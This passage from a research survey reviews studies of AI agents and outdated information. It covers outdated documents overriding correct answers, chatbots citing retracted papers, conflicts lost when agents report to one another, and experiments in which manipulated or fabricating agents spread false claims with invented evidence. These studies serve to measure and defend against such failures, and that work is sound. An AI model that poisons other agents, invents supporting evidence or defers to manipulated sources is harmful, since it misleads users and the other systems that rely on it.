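Much larger models can also give up a correct answer for an outdated one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had reversed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. They first asked the model about each case without a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a document supporting the old answer.

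GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. In a comparison of instructions, an outdated document overturned 30 percent of correct Llama answers and 37 percent of correct Qwen answers when the prompt didn't tell the model to trust it. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Deferring to documents helps when they are current, and the models followed current documents 97 to 100 percent of the time.

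Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 old documents and varied only the date of the question, setting it before or after the document stopped applying. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also gave the document's end date, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

Dates had a large effect on Hu and Ramachandran's models and a small one here, but the two results are compatible. When two notes conflict, their dates show which is newer, but a single old date doesn't show whether anything has changed since. Many old documents are still correct. The large models lacked an expiry date for the document, and they used one when they were given it.

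### Confidence in an outdated answer

If models were less certain about outdated facts, an agent could look up only the facts it was unsure of. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this for facts stored in the weights. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about who governed, coached, chaired or owned something, and used Wikidata to find when the answers changed. A fact had *drifted* if its answer at the model's training cutoff differed from the answer in a 2026 copy of Wikidata.

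The table shows the AUROC of each possible warning signal, averaged over six open models with up to 9 billion parameters, for questions about years after the cutoff. AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen drifted fact than for a randomly chosen fact that hasn't drifted, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the model's output, by eight measures | 0.49–0.54 |
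| Internal signals of truth or uncertainty, by three methods | 0.53–0.56 |
| An internal signal trained to detect drift | 0.87 |

Uncertainty barely helped to tell whether a fact had changed, but it was somewhat better for finding answers that named a former office-holder. Checking the 20 percent of answers with the most uncertain first word or word-piece caught 45 percent of these outdated answers, whereas random checks would catch about 20 percent. However, 31 percent of the outdated answers had less uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

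The last row comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state as it answers. Checking the 20 percent of answers that the probe scored highest caught 63 percent of the outdated ones. To make sure the probe wasn't just recognising jobs with high turnover, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. When the officeholder had changed between the two cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff almost always got the higher drift score. A second probe distinguished answers that had once been true from apparent inventions, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

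These models therefore contain information about which of their facts may have expired, but it barely affects how certain their answers are. Using it requires access to the model's internal state, which people who use a model through a company's website usually lack. The probe was also weaker for facts that rarely appear with dates in public training text, which probably include a single service's request limit. Elbadry and colleagues tested facts in the weights, so it is still unknown whether a similar signal exists for a stale note that an agent reads from its memory store.

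A simpler warning comes from the history of the fact. If a fact changes $\rho$ times a year on average, at a constant rate, the chance that it has changed at least once in $t$ years is

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho t}.$$

On the 92 percent of questions where the fact had changed before the cutoff, this reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than any measure of uncertainty but well below the probe's 0.91 on the same questions. The same calculation works for notes and doesn't use the agent's confidence. If the mapping provider changes its limit once every two years on average, the chance that the limit has changed since a note was written is 39 percent for a year-old note and 4 percent for a month-old one.

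Current evidence suggests that models' stated confidence is no safer to rely on. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models gave their highest confidence ratings to invented answers, at 0.84 before reasoning and 0.76 afterwards. Some research, including *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

### Checking the cited source

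A citation lets readers check an answer against its source, but the source may also be out of date. In August 2026, *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Anyone who followed the citation would have found an official page that matched the outdated answer.

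Most of the outdated answers in their study were easier to catch. They gave seven model set-ups the same search results and asked about facts that had changed after the models' training. When a question asked for a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers and 6 of the 694 current ones. In those 27 cases, the page had the new value but the model did not use it, so comparing the answer with the page would reveal the error.

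Models gave fewer outdated answers when they read more of the source. When a model relied on the short extracts in the search results, 6.4 percent of its answers were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent when it opened a page and cited it. Easier questions could partly explain the difference, but a direct test had a similar result. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was already in the prompt.

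Checking an answer against its source doesn't reveal an outdated statement if the source contains it too. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) studied errors in EU laws that the EU later corrected in separate notices. The French version of one directive originally told firms to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. The original text stays online, so someone who checks an answer of "one year" against it finds the same mistake. Gracia could test 2,082 corrections in a legal dataset used for training models, and in 1,989 cases the dataset lacked the correction and still contained the error.

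Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, close to chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models can use a text's status when the prompt includes it. Gracia's results should be treated with some caution because he or she co-founded a company that develops related tools, and a single AI model did most of the study's reading and judging.

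For the mapping service, an agent should open the provider's current page and look for any notice that replaces the old version. Checking Monday's copy of the documentation isn't enough, because that copy does support a limit of 100.

### Retracted papers as a measured parallel

Journals have retracted flawed papers for decades, so we can measure how often people miss a retraction notice. The parallel with outdated facts is imperfect, because a retracted finding may never have been true. The paper's good standing is the part that has gone out of date. An author who still cites the paper as sound has missed an invalidation, much as an agent does when it uses the old request limit.

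Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year it was retracted. Only 722 of them (5.4 percent) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same way before and after retraction. Most of the earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider list, apart from those on notorious papers, found similar rates of acknowledgment.

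Publicity makes a large difference to whether citing works mention a retraction. Few retractions get as much attention as that of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, which the *Lancet* retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38 percent of the works citing the paper between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the retraction. From 2011 to 2018, 72 percent did, and in 2018 alone, 54 of 61 works did.

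A lack of records doesn't seem to explain the missing acknowledgements. Gracia drew a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex marked 392 as retracted, yet 212 had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. A database notice doesn't help an author who reads a saved copy or takes the reference from another article.

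A retracted result can also spread through articles that don't cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that traced one retracted paper through 35 later articles that used its methods or results, and then through 161 articles that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Someone could have checked every reference in those 23 articles for retractions and still missed the problem.

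Chatbots can also miss retractions. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any article. Requiring five correct answers is a strict standard, but the overviews also included between two and eight of the 15 retracted articles without a warning, depending on the tool.

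In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and flagged the retraction in about half of its 93 answers. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 of its answers, so a low count of retracted citations does not by itself show that a tool recognises retractions. MIT Technology Review, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, asked four research tools about 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited 5 of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions.

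These tests used versions from 2025, and later ones may do better, but McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) give one example of the problem persisting in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*. When they asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a paper as the most relevant without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. A general warning on every answer wouldn't solve the problem. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes chatbots that stopped giving definite verdicts and began calling papers "worth double-checking", which one of the researchers considered useless in practice.

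### Agreement between models

Asking several models may not correct the mistakes of any one of them. Agents that have talked to each other may be repeating a single report, and even models that never exchange messages often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models recognised 29, 25 and 19 of the retractions, and all three answered "not retracted" for 125 papers. If their answers had been independent, all three would have answered "not retracted" for about 98.

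Such agreement is weak evidence that a paper has not been retracted. All three answers were "not retracted" for 78 percent of the retracted papers. In a separate test on valid papers, the models almost never claimed a retraction, so a valid paper would almost always get three such answers. By Bayes' rule, three answers of "not retracted" therefore multiply the odds of a retraction by about 0.78. If the probability of a retraction was 50 percent before, it falls to about 44 percent. If the answers were independent, it would fall to about 38 percent.

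The models often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, but a paper's abstract is normally written before the retraction. This also explains why asking more models doesn't help much. They all had the same uninformative text, and their training data probably overlapped.

Gracia found a similar pattern with questions about EU law. Without documents, all five models gave the uncorrected version on three questions and the corrected version on six. On one of the three, they all said that a safety test for plastic in contact with food was optional, although the correction makes it mandatory. Nine questions are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that all five models can agree on a wrong answer. Walters and colleagues likewise found that, for seven of nine types of failure, other models were more likely to fail questions that GPT-5.6 Luna had failed.

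*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but majority voting doesn't show which one. Many of these errors probably have causes other than outdated law.

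Agreement among better models isn't necessarily more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models or came from the same company. Ten agents that run on one model and read the same old page are an extreme case, since they have the same training and the same evidence.

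Consensus among models can still catch mistakes that only one of them makes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds consensus useful for checking reasoning in science problems, except where all the models share a mistaken convention. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. A fact that was widely published before it became outdated is likely to cause the same kind of shared error.

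### Success at the task

An agent can work well for months while relying on a fact that is about to expire. In the Benefit suite, the largest model in Hu and Ramachandran's study chose the right action every time when given an up-to-date note and the wrong action every time when given an outdated one. It followed the note in both cases, so its perfect score before the change did not indicate how it would perform afterwards.

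Average scores can hide the same risk. In the study by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.5 percent of the open questions correctly with its own web search, but across all question types it opened no page in 53.6 percent of its searches. Relying on extracts usually works because most of them are current. It can lead to errors when an extract is old, but those cases have little effect on the overall score.

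A model's measured accuracy also depends on the test questions. All 12 models that Ahmed and colleagues tested did almost perfectly on medical guidance that had changed years before their training. On recent changes, accuracy fell to 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 76 percent for GPT-4o and 61 percent for the smaller Qwen model. Some recent questions may have been harder, but all of these models would have looked nearly flawless on a test made up of long-settled facts.

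*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a separate score for research agents that counts their use of retracted papers:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations used as support}}.$$

A report with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, gets a high score of 0.95 even if its main conclusion depends on that paper. The score is most informative on disputed topics because retracted papers are concentrated there.

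Some stale facts never cause a visible failure. Suppose the mapping provider raises its limit from 60 requests a minute back to 100, but the agent that runs the nightly import still uses 60. The service accepts every request and all 6,000 records arrive. The import takes 100 minutes instead of 60, but the log shows a successful job every night.

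## Experiments on conflicts lost when agents report to one another

When one agent holds the old limit of 100 and another holds 60, the disagreement is a warning, but only an agent that sees both numbers can notice it. In many systems this is unlikely, because a *lead* agent divides a job among *workers*, each worker reads its part of the material in its own context, and the lead sees only what the workers report. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how many conflicts are lost when workers report to the lead.

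### Planting conflicts in legal documents

The researchers used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work for AI agents. In each task, agents review folders of documents about a company and write a report on the warning signs. The researchers picked numbers that appear in several places and changed them in only some folders. This gave every task between five and seven conflicts, 73 in all. The agents received the usual instructions, which didn't mention the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the reports and counted a conflict as caught only if the report flagged that discrepancy and compared the two numbers accurately.

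The researchers compared three rules on delegation:

- *None*: one agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- *Optional*: the lead can read documents itself, create workers, or do both.
- *Required*: each worker reads an assigned part of the documents, and the lead can't open them.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each rule, on roughly equal budgets. That makes $73 \times 2 \times 3 = 438$ chances to detect a conflict under each rule.

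To find where conflicts vanish, Zhang and colleagues defined *Pair Recall*. Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the two claims that make up conflict $i$, and let $E_i^t$ be the set of those claims present at stage $t$. Then

$$R^t_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\{A_i, B_i\} \subseteq E_i^t\right],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if both claims are present and 0 otherwise. Having one claim out of two scores nothing, because half a contradiction doesn't look like a contradiction.

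Suppose an annual report puts a company's revenue at $40 million, while a loan agreement in another folder puts it at $46 million. The conflict could pass through the four stages like this:

1. *Source Reads*: One worker opens the annual report and another opens the loan agreement. Between them they have read both numbers, so the pair counts.
2. *Worker Reports*: The first worker reports revenue of $40 million. The other summarises the repayment terms and leaves revenue out, so the pair no longer counts.
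3. *Lead Evidence*: The lead has received only the $40 million figure.
4. *Final Report*: The lead gives revenue as $40 million, without a warning.

Both workers summarised their documents accurately, and the conflict still disappeared.

### Where the conflicts disappeared

The table gives Pair Recall at each stage for the three models together, followed by the share of conflicts that the final reports detected.

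| Delegation | Source Reads (%) | Worker Reports (%) | Lead Evidence (%) | Final Report (%) | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | – | 50.2 | 18.3 | 16.2 |
| Optional | 62.8 | 12.8 | 54.8 | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| Required | 68.7 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 13.2 |

Compulsory delegation raised retrieval of both claims from 50.2 to 68.7 percent, but detection fell from 16.2 to 13.2 percent. The workers had collectively read both claims in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of these (35.2 percent). Pair Recall was the same in the workers' reports as in the lead's evidence, so the workers left claims out when they wrote their reports, and the loss did not occur in transmission.

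Single agents also missed most conflicts, but later in the process. They had both numbers in half of all cases and flagged the conflict in only about a third of those. An agent can read two incompatible figures in a large set of documents without comparing them.

The evidence that workers drop claims is much stronger than the evidence that compulsory delegation lowers detection. Overall, detection fell from 16.2 to 13.2 percent, a difference of only 13 conflicts out of 438. It fell from 15.8 to 10.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17.1 to 11.6 percent for GPT-6 Luna, but rose from 15.8 to 17.8 percent for Haiku. Working alone, Haiku had read both claims in only 21.2 percent of cases, so it could benefit most from workers that read more.

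Optional delegation did best for all three models, but this is weak evidence about delegation for the two GPT models, which created workers in fewer than half of their runs. For each of these models, the workers reported both claims for just one conflict in 146. Nearly all the pairs in the leads' evidence came from documents the leads had read themselves. Haiku created workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8 to 30.1 percent, but its lead could also open the documents, which it couldn't do under Required delegation.

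### When one worker reads both claims

Zhang and colleagues then checked how the same model had done alone on the 301 conflicts for which Required's workers had read both claims.

| Who read the two claims under Required | Conflicts | Detected under Required (%) | Detected by a single agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0 | 18.9 |

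Delegation helped when one worker read both conflicting claims and hurt when the claims were split between workers. A worker that sees only one of two conflicting revenue figures has no reason to think revenue is in doubt. Workers left at least one of the claims out of their reports in 73.2 percent of the split cases, compared with 50.5 percent when one worker had read both.

Some split pairs did reach the lead, but it had trouble connecting them. When both claims came from one contributor, the final report flagged 52 of 72 conflicts. When they came from separate reports, it flagged 6 of 35. Who supplied the claims may not explain the whole gap, because a worker that reports both numbers has probably already noticed the conflict and may have pointed it out. Single agents caught 10 of the same 35 conflicts, only four more than the lead.

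Required also changed several things at once. It made delegation compulsory, gave workers separate sets of documents, and barred the lead from the sources. Any of these changes could have caused the losses, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The conflicts were all planted numbers, which are easier to trace than contradictions in meaning. With only two runs per model on 11 tasks, small differences could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also found three cases in which the grader had credited a report for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted conflict.

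### Errors in what the lead asks for

Information also gets distorted on its way from the lead agent to a worker. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for facts such as the publication years of books. A single agent with web search was right on 77 percent of facts from before the models' training cutoffs and 75 percent of later ones. When a lead agent had to delegate each search, accuracy fell from 77 to 66 percent.

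Lead agents often added details to a request, and for recent facts these details were usually wrong. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but did not answer the original question correctly. A single agent can make the same bad guess, but it sees the search results that contradict the guess.

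A lead may also prefer its own outdated or mistaken memory to a worker's finding. One worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, and the lead decided on 2022 and concluded that the worker was wrong. This was rare. Leads challenged correct answers in at most 0.3 percent of cases, so bad requests probably did more damage. (Agents can also argue each other out of a correct belief, which is a separate problem.)

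### Groups whose members hold different facts

The legal agents had to find the conflicting claims before they could report them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) removed that step by giving each agent its facts at the start. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks based on the *hidden profile*, a design from social psychology. Group members all get a shared set of facts that favours a wrong choice. Each member also gets a fact no one else has, and these facts together show which choice is right.

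In one task, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill.

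GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidate tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 that agents mostly solved when given all the facts and mostly failed when given only their own. They added three tasks of their own and five from studies of people. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. The best group, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may share facts more readily.

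People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 60.4 percent of the time with all the facts, and 38.5 percent after discussing facts that were split among them. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 and 23.3 percent in the same two conditions. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of human studies which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already has than on facts only one member has.

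To see whether agents fail to share facts or to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 (% correct) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| One agent summarises every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent's facts appear in its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

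Agents could use the facts once someone had stated them. In the third row, the group held two rounds of discussion before voting, and in each round every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. This recovered most of the loss, even though the agents weren't told that their facts differed.

Part of the original failure comes from the set-up. The standard prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that others might know different things. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might know different things raised their score from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Larger groups seemed to do worse, with 51.4 percent correct for three agents and 2.3 percent for seven. However, most group sizes had only five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between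 sizes.

The legal tasks suggest that disclosure is not the nearly complete remedy it appears to be in HiddenBench, since single agents in those tasks flagged only a third of the conflicts they had read. HiddenBench's evacuation task has 11 short facts and asks a question that depends on them. The legal agents had to notice a contradiction nobody had asked about in folders of documents, while writing about other things. In both cases, an agent needs to have both claims, but in ordinary document work it also needs a reason to compare them.

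### Full histories or short summaries

Engineers disagree about how much of one agent's work another should see. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised sharing an agent's full trace, the complete record of its messages and actions. If one agent builds the background for a copy of the game *Flappy Bird* and another builds the bird, the background may look like *Super Mario Bros.* and the bird may not fit it, because neither agent can see the other's choices.

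The argument for summaries is that models are worse at recalling information from long contexts. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes workers that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a lead agent with workers outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal research test.

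Each side concedes much to the other. Yan accepted that full histories eventually overflow the context and suggested using a model to compress them. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarising can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later, and recommends that workers save their output in files and send the lead a reference. It also considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context. Yan (2026) later reported in *Multi-Agents* that Devin's code reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's history, whereas a stronger model called in for advice should get the full history. These accounts offer useful experience, but they come from companies describing their own products and don't compare the two methods under controlled conditions.

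Controlled tests give some support both to passing on full logs and to passing on notes. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had another agent take over the files. The full event log cut the new agent's median number of steps by 57 to 59 percent, depending on the model, while notes cut it by 20 to 46 percent. The log also raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, compared with 1 to 11 for notes. But the first prompt was about nine times as long with the log as with notes.

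A full history from a weaker model can hinder the model that takes over. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through coding tasks. They kept the edited files in place and varied only the history passed to the new model.

| Switch | Full history (% solved) | Summary by the first model (% solved) | No history (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
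| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

The stronger models did best when they were not given the weaker model's history, while the weaker models did worst without the stronger model's history. A history contains an agent's mistakes as well as its discoveries, and the model that receives it may act on both. Selecting what to pass on can prevent some of this. In a comparison on 50 general-assistant tasks, *AOrchestra* (2026) found that worker agents did better with a selection from the lead agent's history than with all of it or none.

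A summary's usefulness may depend more on what its writer can read than on its length. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In a chain of eight agents, each played one round and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. On the ten games with the largest losses, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the later rounds when each writer saw only the previous note and its own round. When the writer could also read the full record of earlier rounds, the average rose to 3.47 with notes of the same length. Agents that received the record itself scored 4.29, about the same as one agent playing throughout.

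Picking the ten worst games exaggerates the benefit. Across all 56, access to the record recovered about 60 percent of the loss. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a ledger of open questions made little difference. Liu's explanation is that writers drop observations they can't yet interpret, so no later agent can combine them. Each half of a contradiction is such an observation, since the worker with the loan agreement can't identify its revenue figure as important until someone compares it with the other one.

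A report can mention a fact without giving enough detail to use it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a model questions about 37 coding tasks. It answered 92.7 percent correctly from the full record of the work and 52.0 percent from the agents' reports. Over half of the gap involved things the reports had mentioned in too little detail. Adding a mention of a missing fact had no measurable effect, but adding the supporting evidence raised accuracy by 19 points over a mention alone. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) likewise found that success fell more when workers' reports lost their supporting evidence than when they lost their account of progress or their requests. A memory that preserves conflicting claims would have the same limit, since it can keep only what workers write into it.

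Nobody has yet compared full histories with summaries on the planted legal conflicts, but the existing figures allow a rough estimate. If Required's lead had received everything its workers read, it would have had both claims in 68.7 percent of cases instead of 24.4 percent. If it then flagged them as often as the single agents did, it would have detected about 22 percent of the conflicts, compared with the actual 13.2 percent and the 24.2 percent under optional delegation. The estimate is probably too high, because the combined histories would be longer than anything the single agents had to read.

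## Experiments on how wrong and outdated claims pass between agents

Agents that report to one another can lose a true claim or pass on a false one that the next agent accepts, saves and repeats. Nearly all the experiments on how false claims spread use claims that were never true, so applying their results to an outdated request limit, which was once correct, takes some care.

### When the rest of the group agrees on a wrong answer

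The *Mandela effect* is a false memory that many people share. The name comes from people who remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in 13 language models. They took 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks, on subjects such as anachronisms, common misconceptions and sports. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading messages from other agents that all argued for the most tempting wrong answer.

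In a *generic* group, the other agents had no assigned roles and backed each other up. In a *role-based* group, one agent gave the wrong answer, a second added invented details, a third agreed, a fourth spoke as an expert, and the last expressed doubt about the answer before accepting it. The model answered either right after the messages or later, when it had only a summary of the conversation.

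The main measure is the *reality shift rate*, the share of a model's correct answers that turned wrong. If $C$ is the set of questions the model got right alone and $W$ the set it got wrong after hearing from the group, then

$$\sigma = \frac{|W \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

| Model | Generic group, immediately (%) | Generic group, from a summary (%) | Role-based group, immediately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 11 | 35 |
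| GPT-5 | 27 | 3 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 34 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 85 | 99 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67 | 48 | 69 |
| Average of all 13 models | 50 | 39 | 57 |

On average, the models gave up half of their correct answers when a generic group contradicted them. Most of this loss of accuracy remained after the summary, though GPT-5 recovered almost completely and Llama 3.1 8B got worse. The largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest, so a bigger model wasn't always safer.

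Xu and colleagues also report results from summaries of role-based groups, but for 10 of the 13 models these conflict with the study's own error rates. For example, GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.67 percent of its correct answers. It got 17.6 percent of questions wrong when alone, so that loss could have raised its error rate to 19 percent at most, but the reported rate is 39.3 percent. The results from generic groups are therefore better evidence of how long the effect lasts.

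A model instructed to mislead wrote the other agents' messages. The study therefore measures how often one agent gives in to a unanimous group, an extreme case of the rumour problem, rather than how a falsehood spreads through a group. Some of the tasks, such as closing brackets in the right order, also have little to do with memory.

Larger groups were not always more persuasive. The effect of a generic group levelled off at about seven agents. The effect of a role-based group peaked at six, and with nine or more agents the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, coordinated group arouses suspicion. But the mix of roles also changed with group size. The last speaker was the converted doubter in groups of five to eight, and an agent that merely agreed in groups of nine or more.

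Two kinds of instruction reduced the effect. *Cognitive anchoring* tells the agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge and justify any later change to that answer. *Source scrutiny* tells it to examine the conversation for signs of manipulation. When GPT-4o faced a role-based group, anchoring cut its shift rate from 56 to 17 percent, and scrutiny to 25 percent.

Extra training also worked, but it could make an agent reject good advice. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of successful resistance cut its shift rate from 99.5 to 18.2 percent. But the model then abandoned 38.5 percent of its correct answers when the other agents gave the right answer. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1 percent, while the shift rate against misleading groups was 21.5 percent. Across their tests, Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 74 percent.

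These defences could make an agent reject a correct update. An agent that anchors on its own knowledge would defend the old limit of 100 against other agents that had read the new page. The test with truthful groups doesn't cover this case, because it includes only questions that the agent had already answered correctly.

### False claims that outlast their source

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited one agent's weights so that it would make a false claim, for instance that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. They also trained it to support its answers with detailed evidence, which it could invent. The agent then talked freely in a group chat for three rounds with four unaltered agents running the same small open model.

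On 1,000 such facts, the unaltered agents ended up giving the false answer 42 percent of the time with Vicuna 7B, 38 percent with Llama 3 8B and 51 percent with Gemma 7B, though they had almost never given it on their own. In a separate test, a single Vicuna agent accepted 48 percent of false answers when it read only the statement, and 87 percent when the statement came with invented evidence.

Some agents also saved the chat in a searchable store. They later answered questions using ten passages from the store, without the chat in view. They gave the false answer 40.5, 40.4 and 50.7 percent of the time with the three models, about as often as in the chat.

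Later work has added private notes, a shared source of evidence, and the removal of whoever started the falsehood. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, used 540 invented claims and a simulated web that all agents could search. Some agents, the *fabricators*, promoted a claim, and the honest agents judged it for themselves. Each round had four steps:

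1. Every agent searches the web for the claim.
2. It reads its neighbours' messages and says whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain.
3. It rewrites its private notes to include what it has read and concluded.
4. If it accepts the claim, it publishes an article in support.

Other agents can find that article in the next round and treat it as further evidence. Across ten models, as many as 96 percent of honest agents accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell when the researchers silenced the fabricators but left the notes and articles in place. It also stayed high when honest agents never published anything, so it didn't depend on the rule that believers must publish.

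Refutations of the specific claim and corrections from the platform worked better than general precautions taken in advance. Acceptance fell from 84.4 percent to as little as 27.8 percent, but no method eliminated the false beliefs.

Deleting the messages that spread a claim can also help. In one test in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), hostile agents wrote on a shared message board that someone was travelling all week. Other agents had accepted this in 220 cases, and removing the repeated claims helped them answer correctly. But deletion also led agents to change sound decisions. In a task where hostile agents steered others towards poor assignments, removing messages cut the share of agents that repeated their choice from 82 to 60 percent when a better option existed, and from 97 to 55 percent when their choice was already as good as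 any other.

### When no agent intends to deceive

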